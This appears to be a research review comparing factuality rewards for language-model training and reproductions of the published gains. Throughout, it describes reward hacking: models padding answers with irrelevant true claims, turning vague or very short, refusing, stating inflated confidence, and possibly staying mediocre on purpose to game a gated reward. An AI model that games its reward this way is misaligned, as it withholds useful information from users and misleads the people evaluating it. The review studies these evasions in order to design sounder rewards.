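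Persuasive phrases should threaten claim verification less than they did the evaluators in Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, which read whole solutions, including assurances that the answer was right. A claim extractor would probably discard such assurances before any judge saw them, because a search can't check them. Retrieval also works somewhat like the known answers in that experiment, because it shows the judge what the answer should be. If revealing 1% of the answers was enough to discourage empty persuasion, a search that settles half of the claims might also discourage it.

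The comparison does not hold for evasive answers that are true. The mathematics model had to give a number, so checking it against the correct answer caught every error. A true but vague answer such as "in the 1910s" passes a check against a document or known answer unless the grader requires the exact year.

Known answers also can't correct errors about isolated facts. They discouraged a habit that was the same in every solution, but learning the dates of other bridges doesn't help a model date this one.

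The result for news summaries probably transfers best, because the reward measured support from a document and the policy responded by giving fewer details. The scorers in that experiment were small and old, and a modern verifier would catch more false statements. But it would be no more likely to reject a short summary without figures, because everything in such a summary can be true. The agreement checks would not reject it either.

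## Which reward designs make these evasions costly, and what do they encourage instead?

If a short summary without numbers can pass every check, making the checks more accurate will not make a model write more useful summaries. Several groups have instead changed the reward by adding terms for detail or relevance, deducting from it for each claim, or withholding it entirely when a response contains even one error.

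### Paying for detail and relevance

The reward that Chen and colleagues designed has three terms. For a response with $S$ supported claims out of $T$, it is

$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \ln(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer beats the original model's}]$$

The detail term grows with the number of supported claims, but each further claim adds less. For the relevance term, the original model (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) answers the same question and then judges whether its answer or the trained model's is better. Malformed responses get −1.

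The table shows the results of training with different reward terms. The figures are averages over six sets of questions, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
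| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone produced answers with more true claims and far fewer unsupported ones, but GPT-4o preferred them less often. Adding the detail term further improved both factuality measures but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues found that these answers contained general, correct statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate to 51.8% with the detail term and 54.4% without it.

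The main evasion in this experiment was irrelevance, not brevity. This is surprising because Chen and colleagues also report that training on factuality alone made responses much shorter. Two features of the set-up may explain the difference. The 1 in the denominator already rewards longer responses, since one correct claim earns 0.5 and fifty correct claims earn 0.98. Some shortening also happened before reinforcement learning, when Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on whichever of ten sampled responses had the highest precision. The model's supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 at that stage, and reinforcement learning on the precision term then raised them to 30.0.

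They also tried DPO, using pairs of responses that differed in precision but were within 10% of each other in length, so that the model could not learn to prefer short answers. Precision reached 67.8%, almost the same as with precision and relevance together, but the win rate was only 37.8%, so matching lengths did not preserve quality.

The effect of the small detail term is harder to interpret. At $\lambda = 0.01$, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward. The model trained with this term also had higher precision, so it would probably have scored higher even under the precision-only reward. The precision-only run had apparently not found the best policy for its own reward, and its win rate might have fallen further with more training.

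At $\lambda = 0.1$, the detail term can make up for losing the relevance bonus if the model multiplies $1+S$ by 2.7, whereas at $\lambda = 0.01$ the model would have to multiply it by about 22,000. That fits the last row, where the win rate dropped below 50% again.

Chen and colleagues chose precision plus relevance for their main model. Its precision was 23.1 points higher than the original's, and it made 23% more supported claims. The gains were largest on Factory-Hard, a set of difficult, human-checked prompts, where precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. Factory-Hard was the only set on which the win rate was below half, at 47.1%. Filler would produce that pattern, but other changes in the answers could too.

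None of the reward's three terms measures how specific a claim is. When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model invented a founder and a number of emergency visits. The trained model left both out and added the street address, as the reward is meant to encourage. But it also wrote that the hospital offers a broad range of specialties and that, like many others, it responded to COVID-19. These sentences are relevant, and a search would support them, but they tell the reader very little.

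### One contradiction cancels the reward

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* calls its veto Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). A response earns 0 if it contradicts the retrieved documents and 1 otherwise. The verifier is instructed not to treat omissions as errors and to pass claims that the documents don't mention.

A veto removes the reward for filler. If a response passes with probability $P$, and a new claim independently avoids contradiction with probability $q$, the longer response passes with probability $Pq$, which can't exceed $P$. True statements about garden design therefore can't offset a false date, although they can under $S/(T+1)$. Deleting a doubtful claim always raises the probability of passing.

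The table compares Binary RAR with a continuous VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. The ten tests in the last row include AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which use a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
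| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 18.7 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The VeriScore reward in this comparison seems to have had no relevance term. The drop in AlpacaEval score therefore resembles Chen and colleagues' precision-only result, and is weak evidence against their full reward.

Binary RAR cut the average number of claims per biography from 30.0 to 13.6, while the average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

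The trained model's abstentions also look calibrated. It declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, and 27.5% of the science questions in GPQA. On the questions it attempted, its PopQA accuracy was 40.2%, up from 22.3% before training, and its GPQA accuracy was 60.9%, up from 49.4%. These figures imply that correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all PopQA questions and from 49% to 44% of all GPQA questions. When the prompt required it to answer every question, its accuracy was within a percentage point of the original model's.

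#### Why the model did not refuse everything

Binary RAR gives a correct answer and a refusal the same reward of 1, so on the reward alone, refusing is better whenever the model has any doubt. The counterweight is the KL penalty. For a reward $r$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, the value used for Qwen3-8B, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of an accepted response by $e^{1000}$ relative to a rejected one. Rejected responses almost never appear, and the accepted ones keep their original proportions. Suppose the starting model answers the bridge question with 1912 in 45% of samples, 1913 in 30%, 1915 in 20% and "I don't know" in 5%. Only 1913 and "I don't know" are accepted, so the ideal policy answers 1913 in 86% of samples and declines in 14%. If the starting model had never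 produced 1913, the ideal policy would always decline.

This is an advantage over a continuous reward, which keeps training the model to separate good responses from slightly better ones. A response scoring 0.95 would gain a factor of $e^{50}$ over one scoring 0.90, even if the difference came from a line of filler.

But the same formula offers little protection for detail that the model usually gets wrong. If 90% of a model's answers are detailed and pass 1% of the time, and 10% are vague and pass half the time, vague answers make up 85% of what passes. A model that keeps the original proportions among accepted answers would therefore give mostly vague ones.

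Training confirmed part of this worry. In one experiment with $\beta = 0.001$, the model earned the binary reward with brief, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell, although *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes this reward as inherently resistant to hacking. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. The model was probably the smaller Qwen3-4B, since Qwen3-8B kept its score at 0.001. The two values lead to nearly the same policy in the ideal formula, so the stronger penalty presumably helped by slowing the drift during training.

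Early stopping also partly explains why the model's general abilities survived. Training ended if the score on any general test fell by more than 10%, and the reported results come from those same tests. The VeriScore run also stopped early, at 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000, but it had already lost 23% on AlpacaEval.

#### Answers that nothing can contradict

The verifier accepts "I don't know", vague dates like "in the 1910s" and any made-up claim too obscure for the documents to cover. Obscure made-up claims could be a large loophole, since the searches in the VeriScore study rarely contradicted a claim outright. Binary RAR also searches a small set of pages that the developers saved in advance for each prompt, so if an answer changes the subject, the verifier may have nothing relevant to check it against.

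The biography results suggest that the model did not exploit this gap much. The scorer counts a claim as incorrect unless the evidence supports it, and the claims it counted as incorrect fell from about 21 per biography to 5. No test measured how specific the remaining claims were.

Three variants of the reward help show why it resists gaming. One made VeriScore a yes-or-no reward with a threshold of 0.5, and the general quality of answers still suffered. Another used the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, and the model learned to write true but less relevant statements. A third asked the same verifier for a rating from 0 to 10, and the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. A two-valued reward is therefore not enough by itself, because padding can lift a share of claims over a threshold even though it can't remove a contradiction from a response.

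The case studies show the same evasions. In one, a model trained on VeriScore wrote superficial, high-level text where the Binary RAR model gave structured detail. In another, a general-quality judge raised its rating by only 0.1 after a factual error was corrected. These are selected examples, so they don't establish how common the problems were.

*Only Say What You Know* reports a less favourable outside comparison. Several models were trained with both rewards and scored with F1@K, which counts missing detail as well as errors. The table gives averages over five question sets.

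| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Neither reward was clearly better, and neither had much effect on the two smaller Qwen models. On biographies, Qwen3-8B's F1@K was 39.90 before Binary RAR and 40.05 after. F1@K would have risen noticeably if precision had doubled with no loss of correct claims, so this run did not reproduce the original result. These were baselines for a rival method, and differences in data or settings may explain the gap.

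### A fixed cost for each claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, replaced the average with a sum. Their system, CURE, makes the model reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. In the last stage of training the reward is

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{N} (z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if evidence supports claim $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. The response gets −1 instead if its format is wrong or if its score for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness to the reasoning is too low (the thresholds are all 0.7).

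A claim with probability $q$ of being supported adds $q - 0.6$ to the reward on average, so it is worth stating whenever $q$ is above 60%. Fifty claims that are each 80% likely to be right have an expected reward of 10, while a single certain claim earns 0.4 despite its higher precision. If the deduction per claim were 1 instead of 0.6, even a true claim would earn nothing, and the best policy would be to make no claims. Liu and Wang also tried a deduction of 1, and the model became conservative and recalled fewer facts.

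Under this formula, a certain but irrelevant claim earns 0.4, twice the expected reward of a relevant claim that is 80% likely to be right. Only the relevance threshold discourages such filler, and it seems to apply to the answer as a whole, so a mostly relevant answer could include some. The policy also writes its own list of claims, so it might earn more by splitting one fact into two.

In the worked example that Liu and Wang use to teach the format, the claim that "two demonstrators were killed" before the Haymarket riot has a confidence of 0.4, while "several" has 0.95. The final answer deliberately keeps only the vaguer claim. At those probabilities, the claims would earn −0.2 and +0.35 respectively. Choosing the vaguer claim is honest here because historical sources disagree on the number. When the model can reliably produce the exact figure, summing the rewards for each claim at least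 doesn't favor leaving it out, because stating both claims earns credit for each.

CURE and Chen and colleagues' method raised precision on biographies by similar amounts over the same untrained Llama model. Liu and Wang measured a gain of 20.2 points for CURE, from 45.7% to 65.9%, and Chen and colleagues measured a gain of 21.2 points for their method, from 25.9% to 47.1%. Liu and Wang describe CURE's 65.9% as a 39.9% improvement on the earlier method, but they copied the 47.1% from the earlier paper, and the different scores for the untrained model show that the two teams' measurements don't match.

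The factuality reward also contributed little to CURE's gain in precision. On biographies, precision rose from 49.2% to 64.7% after the model learned to adjust its confidence, then to 65.9% after training on the factuality reward. Most of the improvement probably came from filtering, since the system drops claims with a stated confidence below 0.8 from the final answer.

Liu and Wang taught confidence separately because putting it in the reward had failed. They had added $1 - (z_k - p_k)^2$ for each claim, where $p_k$ is the stated confidence, to reward the model for being sure of true claims and unsure of false ones. Most claims were true by then, so the model could easily score well by stating high confidence on every claim, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. A false claim with a stated confidence of 0 also earns $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$, so a model could raise its reward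 by adding claims it knows to be false. They avoided both problems by using DPO on pairs of responses with the same claims but different confidence scores.

### Salience weights and a gate

In long medical answers, a model can dilute its error rate with trivial statements or say less to avoid the penalty. The reward in *Baichuan-M3* has separate countermeasures for these two evasions.

Against dilution, the program merges claims with similar meanings and gives each remaining claim $c$ a weight $w_c$. The factuality term is

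$$r_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\sum_{c\,\in\,\text{failed}} w_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where failed claims are those that the verifier refutes or can't confirm. Merging should stop a model from gaining by repetition. The weights are less convincing as a defence against filler, because they measure how closely a claim resembles a sentence in the response, not how well it answers the question. A plain sentence of filler closely resembles the claim extracted from it and so gets a high weight, while a doubtful detail buried in a long sentence may get a lower one.

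The gate $\lambda(r_{\text{task}})$ discourages excessive caution by keeping the penalty close to zero until the answer does well on the medical task. A model that is still learning to give adequate advice therefore gains almost nothing by saying less. With the published settings, $\lambda$ is 0.007 at a task score of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95.

The gate may create an evasion of its own. Suppose half of a response's claims fail, by weight.

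| Task score | Gate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.45 |

For any fixed failure rate above 8%, improving a medical answer lowers its total reward within some range of task scores. A model that can't easily remove its errors could therefore earn more reward by staying mediocre. This follows from the formula, but *Baichuan-M3* does not report this behaviour.

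The medical part of the reward also changes during training. A program searches high-scoring responses for faults that the current criteria miss and drafts new criteria, which human experts check. A new criterion takes effect only if the fault is common, and the system retires it once the model stops violating it. This process can respond to evasions that nobody predicted, but a retired criterion no longer prevents the fault from coming back.

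### Supervised training on reliable steps

The main method in *Only Say What You Know*, calibration-aware generation, starts with supervised training rather than a reward. To create the training data, VeriScore grades each step of a model's reasoning, and a threshold turns the grades into "reliable" and "unreliable" labels. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, removing or softening whatever came from unreliable steps. The model learns to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer. Smaller models go through a further stage in which they write their own responses and learn to match a larger trained model's token probabilities.

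In a sample of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained nothing beyond the original reasoning and answer. Because VeriScore is applied to a fixed set of examples, the model can't search for responses that VeriScore wrongly scores highly, as it can in reinforcement learning. The model can still pick up habits from the examples, though, and the instruction for GPT-5 to soften unreliable content might teach it to hedge or be vague.

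The average F1@K of Qwen3-8B rose from 65.63 to 69.11, then to 70.63 after the further stage, while that of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.51 to 71.79. Both models scored higher than with either reinforcement learning reward in the same comparison. The Qwen models' final answers were 56% to 63% shorter, so much of the deleted text must have contained few supported claims. A baseline that declined whole questions scored 30.24 on Qwen3-8B, which suggests that dropping doubtful claims one at a time preserves far more than refusing to answer.

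The model's answers also grew longer when the experimenters changed unreliable labels to reliable ones, and shorter when they made the opposite change.

### Reliability-weighted evidence

Standard GRPO can't treat the true and false claims in a response differently. To change that, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, traced each claim in a model's reasoning back to the tokens that expressed it and gave those tokens their own advantage:

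$$\hat{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,f\,|A|$$

Here $A$ is the advantage of the whole response, $f$ is a factual score from −1 to 1, and $w$ is the reliability of that score. If a losing response has $A = -0.5$ and contains a well-supported claim with $f = 0.8$ and $w = 0.9$, that claim's tokens get +0.31. Training makes the true claim more likely even though it discourages the rest of the response.

To estimate $w$, the program removes the evidence sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score hardly changes, the first verdict probably did not depend on the evidence. This targets content-free phrases that score well whatever the documents contain. With the published settings, a score that does not change at all gets a weight of 0.31, so such a phrase would still earn a reduced reward.

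The weighting may penalize invented claims too little. A true claim usually loses its support when the key sentence is removed, so its weight is close to 1. A false claim may get the same low score with or without the sentence, which would reduce its weight to 0.31. If the factual scores are +0.9 and −0.9, the true claim adds 0.9 and the false one subtracts only 0.28. A claim with a 24% chance of being true would then have an expected factual reward of zero, the same as reasoning that makes no factual claims.

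The rest of the reward limits these evasions by giving +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one. It gives no credit for a justified refusal.

Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 17.9 on four hallucination tests before training, 23.2 after GRPO with rewards for format and correct answers, and 25.4 with FARCA. Rewarding correct answers therefore contributed more to the improvement than the factual scores did. Removing either the tracing of claims to tokens or the reliability weights lowered the score by about one point. FARCA also scored ten points higher than GRPO on MATH-500, although the mathematics problems in training had no factual scores. Xie and colleagues do not isolate the cause of this gain, which makes it harder to attribute the smaller factual gains to the reward alone.

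### What a reward has to price

We can compare the designs using five hypothetical answers to a request for a biography. The detailed answer makes 20 relevant claims, 16 supported and 4 contradicted. The short answer makes 5 specific, correct claims, and the vague answer makes 5 correct claims that would fit many people. The padded answer adds 15 true but irrelevant claims to the short answer. The fifth answer is a refusal.

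The table uses $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\mu = 0.1$ for the reward of Chen and colleagues and assumes their judge gives the relevance bonus only to the first three answers.

| Answer | Chen and colleagues | Binary RAR | Liu and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with errors | 0.89 | 0 | 4 |
| Short and specific | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| Short and vague | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| Padded | 0.98 | 1 | 8, or −1 if judged irrelevant |
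| Refusal | 0 | 1 | 0, or −1 if judged irrelevant |

Only the sum that Liu and Wang use gives correct detail a clear value, and it ranks the detailed answer above the short one even though the detailed answer contains four errors. Whether that ranking is desirable depends on how much harm an error does, and a developer can set the penalty per claim accordingly.

To discourage filler, a reward needs to penalize each irrelevant claim separately. A single judgement on the whole answer lets filler through if the rest is good enough, and under Chen and colleagues' reward the padded answer scores higher even without the bonus.

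A justified refusal should get a higher reward than a wrong answer and a lower one than a right answer. Binary RAR rewards it as much as a right answer and relies on the KL penalty to keep the model answering. Chen and colleagues encourage guessing by giving a justified refusal no reward beyond a possible relevance bonus.

Specificity has no price in any column, since the short and vague answers tie throughout. One possible remedy is to multiply each term in Liu and Wang's sum by CORE's weight for how informative the claim is, which for the bridge was 4.6 for the exact year and 2.3 for the decade. For a model that is certain of the decade and gives the year a probability $p$, the year is the better answer when

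$$4.6\,(p - 0.6) > 2.3\,(1 - 0.6), \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.8$$

The model would do best to give the year when it is more than 80% sure of it, give the decade when it is not, and make no claim when it is less than 60% sure even of the decade. The program would have to count only the more specific of two overlapping claims, or the model could collect both rewards. It would also need a reliable estimate of how informative each claim is, and training would push the model to exploit errors in that estimate too.

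## Do models trained on factuality rewards become more accurate?

A model can become more accurate by answering more questions correctly or by making fewer false statements. The second is easier because the model only has to leave out what it is unsure of. Most published gains are of this second kind, and they come from the teams that designed the rewards. Each team chose its own starting model, questions and scoring program, which makes the gains hard to compare.

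Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five methods and tested them under the same conditions. FLAME and FactAlign train the model on batches of responses collected in advance. KnowRL, FAITH and the method of Chen and colleagues use reinforcement learning on responses that the model produces during training.

### Five methods on one model

All five methods started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After any supervised training a method required, Amatya and colleagues kept the model's existing parameters fixed and used the method's reward to train a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that modifies the model's output.

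The short-answer test used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-4o graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The long-answer test used 495 requests for biographies and 253 fact-seeking instructions. VeriScore checked the claims in those answers against web search results.

Each comparison with the untrained model used the same prompts for both models. For short answers, McNemar's significance test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. For long answers, the program resampled the prompts at random 10,000 times to estimate how much the average difference varied. Holm's correction made the threshold for significance stricter because the study made many comparisons.

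No method significantly raised accuracy on either set of short questions.

| Model | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA wrong | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
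| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

The model trained with Chen and colleagues' method answered 18 more SimpleQA questions correctly than the untrained model, but it also gave 380 more wrong answers. The reward did not cause this. After supervised training alone, the model already answered 5.4% of the questions correctly and declined to answer only 41.6%. The large losses on TruthfulQA also appeared before the reward was used.

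The reward stage changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 percentage points for any method. The model trained with Chen and colleagues' reward corrected 38 TruthfulQA answers but got wrong 42 that it had previously answered correctly. Reinforcement learning did no better than training on responses collected in advance.

The table shows the biography results. The last two columns count only claims relevant to the request, and F1@20 treats 20 supported claims as full recall.

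| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1@20, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

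Only two of the long-answer gains were statistically significant, and both were on biographies. FAITH raised the precision of relevant claims from 28.3 to 37.2, but its answers were usually about one word long and its F1@20 was close to zero. Chen and colleagues' method raised the F1@20 of relevant claims by 1.7 points. KnowRL significantly lowered precision.

### Scoring each method with the others' rewards

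Rewards that all measure factuality should broadly agree about which answers are better. To test whether the five rewards do, Amatya and colleagues scored each model's answers with every method's reward. The table shows how much each score differs from the score for the untrained model's answers. It omits the FAITH model's answers, which were too short for a fair comparison.

| Answers from | FLAME's reward | FactAlign's reward | KnowRL's reward | Reward of Chen and colleagues | FAITH's reward |
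|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.25 | +0.050 | 0 | +2.16 |
| FactAlign | −0.01 | +0.05 | +0.026 | 0 | +0.03 |
| KnowRL | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.004 | 0 | −0.32 |
| Chen and colleagues | −0.40 | −2.24 | −0.349 | +1.028 | −3.97 |

FLAME's reward scored the untrained model's answers above the FLAME-trained model's. KnowRL's and FAITH's rewards both scored the FLAME-trained model's answers above the untrained model's, although the FLAME-trained model did not improve significantly on any benchmark. Only the rewards from FactAlign and from Chen and colleagues scored their own trained model's answers clearly above the untrained model's.

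Even that preference is little evidence of factuality for Chen and colleagues' model, because their reward gives −1 to any response without the required reasoning format, and every other model failed that check. The comparison also divides three of the rewards by response length, so it does not measure exactly what those methods maximised in training. Still, it shows that a high score under one reward is weak evidence of a high score under another.

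### How scoring choices change the results

Differences between the trained models were often smaller than the effect of scoring the same answers in another way.

| Change in scoring | Effect on the same answers |
|---|---|
| Leave out irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on instructions |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
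| Raise the recall target $K$ from 5 to 29 | The untrained model's F1@K on biographies falls from 44.2 to 33.1 |
| Replace GPT-4o with another grader | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades change |

The figures in the first two rows exclude FAITH, whose answers contain almost no claims.

These changes matter more because they differed between models. On the fact-seeking instructions, the method of Chen and colleagues had a precision of 62.4, compared with 61.8 for the untrained model. When only relevant claims were counted, the method scored lower than the untrained model, at 47.1 compared with 49.1. On biographies, the same filter moved the method from slightly below the untrained model to slightly above it. None of these four differences between the method and the untrained model was significant.

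The choice of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article, Chen and colleagues' method had significantly higher precision than the untrained model. The article passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web results supported, so this check treats many true claims as unsupported. Still, the finding of no improvement in precision depends partly on the evidence used.

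VeriScore sets its recall target, $K$, to the median number of claims in the compared models' answers, so the target depends on which models are included. Amatya and colleagues kept $K$ at 20 for biographies. Adding one more training run to the comparison would have raised it to 23, and the 1.7-point gain would no longer have been significant. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the number of supported claims.

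Repeating the same evaluation gives a different score. Two runs of VeriScore extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the responses. In a separate test with SAFE, two scorings of one model on 64 prompts differed by 1.5 points in F1@100. A gain of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of improvement unless a paired test on many prompts confirms it.

Research teams also report different scores for the same untrained model. Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% precision for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies, about halfway between the figures from Chen and colleagues and from Liu and Wang. Those two figures differ by about 20 points, nearly as much as the gain Chen and colleagues report from training.

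#### The human audit

In the reproduction study, two authors checked 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models. They worked independently and did not see the automatic verdicts. For each claim, they read the surrounding text and up to ten search results, then judged whether the results supported the claim.

The annotators agreed with each other on 78% of the claims. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" verdicts. VeriScore therefore seems to underestimate precision. If the same error rates applied to all the untrained model's biographies, about 17 of the 27.6 claims in an average biography would be supported, compared with the 12 that VeriScore counted. This estimate is rough because the audit sampled equal numbers of supported and unsupported verdicts instead of drawing claims at random.

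Because of these errors, if a model learns to leave out ten claims that VeriScore would reject, the search results may have supported three or four of them. The model's measured precision would rise, but readers would lose some correct information along with the model's mistakes.

### Does the reproduction refute the published gains?

Amatya and colleagues did not train long enough to test the gains in precision and detail that Chen and colleagues reported. They ran 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. They also trained an adapter instead of the whole model but kept the original learning rate, which is probably low, since adapters usually need a higher rate than full training.

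In the first run of this method, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. A second run, which restored a missing relevance term, behaved similarly. Because the model barely learned to raise its reward, we can't infer from these runs how a larger increase would affect accuracy. The result shows only what this small training budget achieved, so the original gain may still be real.

The reproductions of the other methods also had weaknesses. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, apart from the rerun just described, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. FLAME is designed to train a model on its own answers, but in the common comparison its supervised data included answers from an older 70-billion-parameter model, which may have weakened the method.

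Tests closer to the original conditions gave mixed results. Under SAFE, the FactAlign team's released model improved on its starting model by 2.7 points in F1@100 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). Supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4 per response, while unsupported ones fell from 14.7 to 12.0. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without FactAlign's general-purpose data, F1@100 fell by 2.6 points.

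They also rebuilt FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. The table gives FActScore on biographies after ordinary training and after FLAME's version of it.

| Training | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised training | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary supervised training, then ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| FLAME's supervised training | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| FLAME's supervised training, then FLAME's DPO | 47.9 | 54.2 |

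In both sets of results, FLAME produced a more factual model than ordinary training with DPO. But its DPO stage, which uses factual precision to choose the better responses, slightly lowered FActScore both times. FLAME did better in the reproduction mainly because it avoided most of the drop in factuality that ordinary DPO caused.

Amatya and colleagues contacted the teams behind all five papers about differences between the papers and the released code. Only the FAITH team had replied by the time the study appeared. They supplied data for the retrieval stage, which the reproduction had left out, and confirmed that one of the original configurations was lost.

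As safeguards in their evaluation, Chen and colleagues used different language models to check claims in training and in testing, and they replaced the smaller helpfulness judge from training with GPT-4o. But both claim checkers followed the same procedure and gave credit for true but irrelevant claims. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human validation and that training might have adapted the model to this procedure.

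### Other tests of similar rewards

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* gives some outside support for the published gains. Its longer run with a VeriScore reward greatly reduced measured errors, but the general quality of the answers also fell.

*Only Say What You Know* found much smaller effects on precision when it trained models with both VeriScore rewards and Binary RAR.

| Model | Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
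|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Precision | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Recall | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Precision | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recall | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The Llama model's higher F1@K came entirely from recall. It made more supported claims, but its precision didn't change, so it must also have made more unsupported ones. On Factory-Hard, its precision fell from 58.9 to 50.1 with the VeriScore reward, whereas Chen and colleagues reported a large rise on that set. The paper gives few details of how long these baseline runs lasted, which limits the comparison.

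A third test measured whether answers still contained the information users needed. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the precision term in Chen and colleagues' reward with a stricter one that gives 1 only if every sentence is supported, and kept the terms for detail and relevance. To measure coverage, they had language models write a checklist for each question, listing the points a good answer should include.

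| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 19.4 |
| Support, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 22.3% | 8.9 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 46.1% | 17.8 |

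The DeepSeek model more than doubled its share of fully supported answers, but it made fewer than half as many claims and covered much less of the checklist. Adding a reward for detail did not prevent this. Replacing the detail reward with one for checklist coverage gave a better balance, though the evaluation partly favours this version because it uses the same kind of checklist as the reward.

The result for Qwen is less clear. Its average coverage fell mainly because coverage in biographies written without a source text dropped from 39% to 4%. Every reward led to a similar drop in these biographies, including one that rewarded only coverage, so the detail term is unlikely to be the cause.

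The results for the DeepSeek biographies also depended heavily on the judge. Of the biographies written without a source after training with the detail reward, Gemini 3 Flash rated 16% as fully supported, while GPT-OSS-120B rated 41% as fully supported. Wang and colleagues attribute the generally poor results on these biographies to the starting models' limited knowledge.

### Can training improve factual recall?

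A model can make fewer errors by refusing doubtful questions, without recalling more facts. Requiring an answer to every question separates these effects. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* required Qwen3-8B to answer every question, neither Binary RAR nor the VeriScore reward changed its accuracy on PopQA or GPQA by more than a percentage point. The reduction in wrong answers therefore came mostly from the model choosing which questions to answer.

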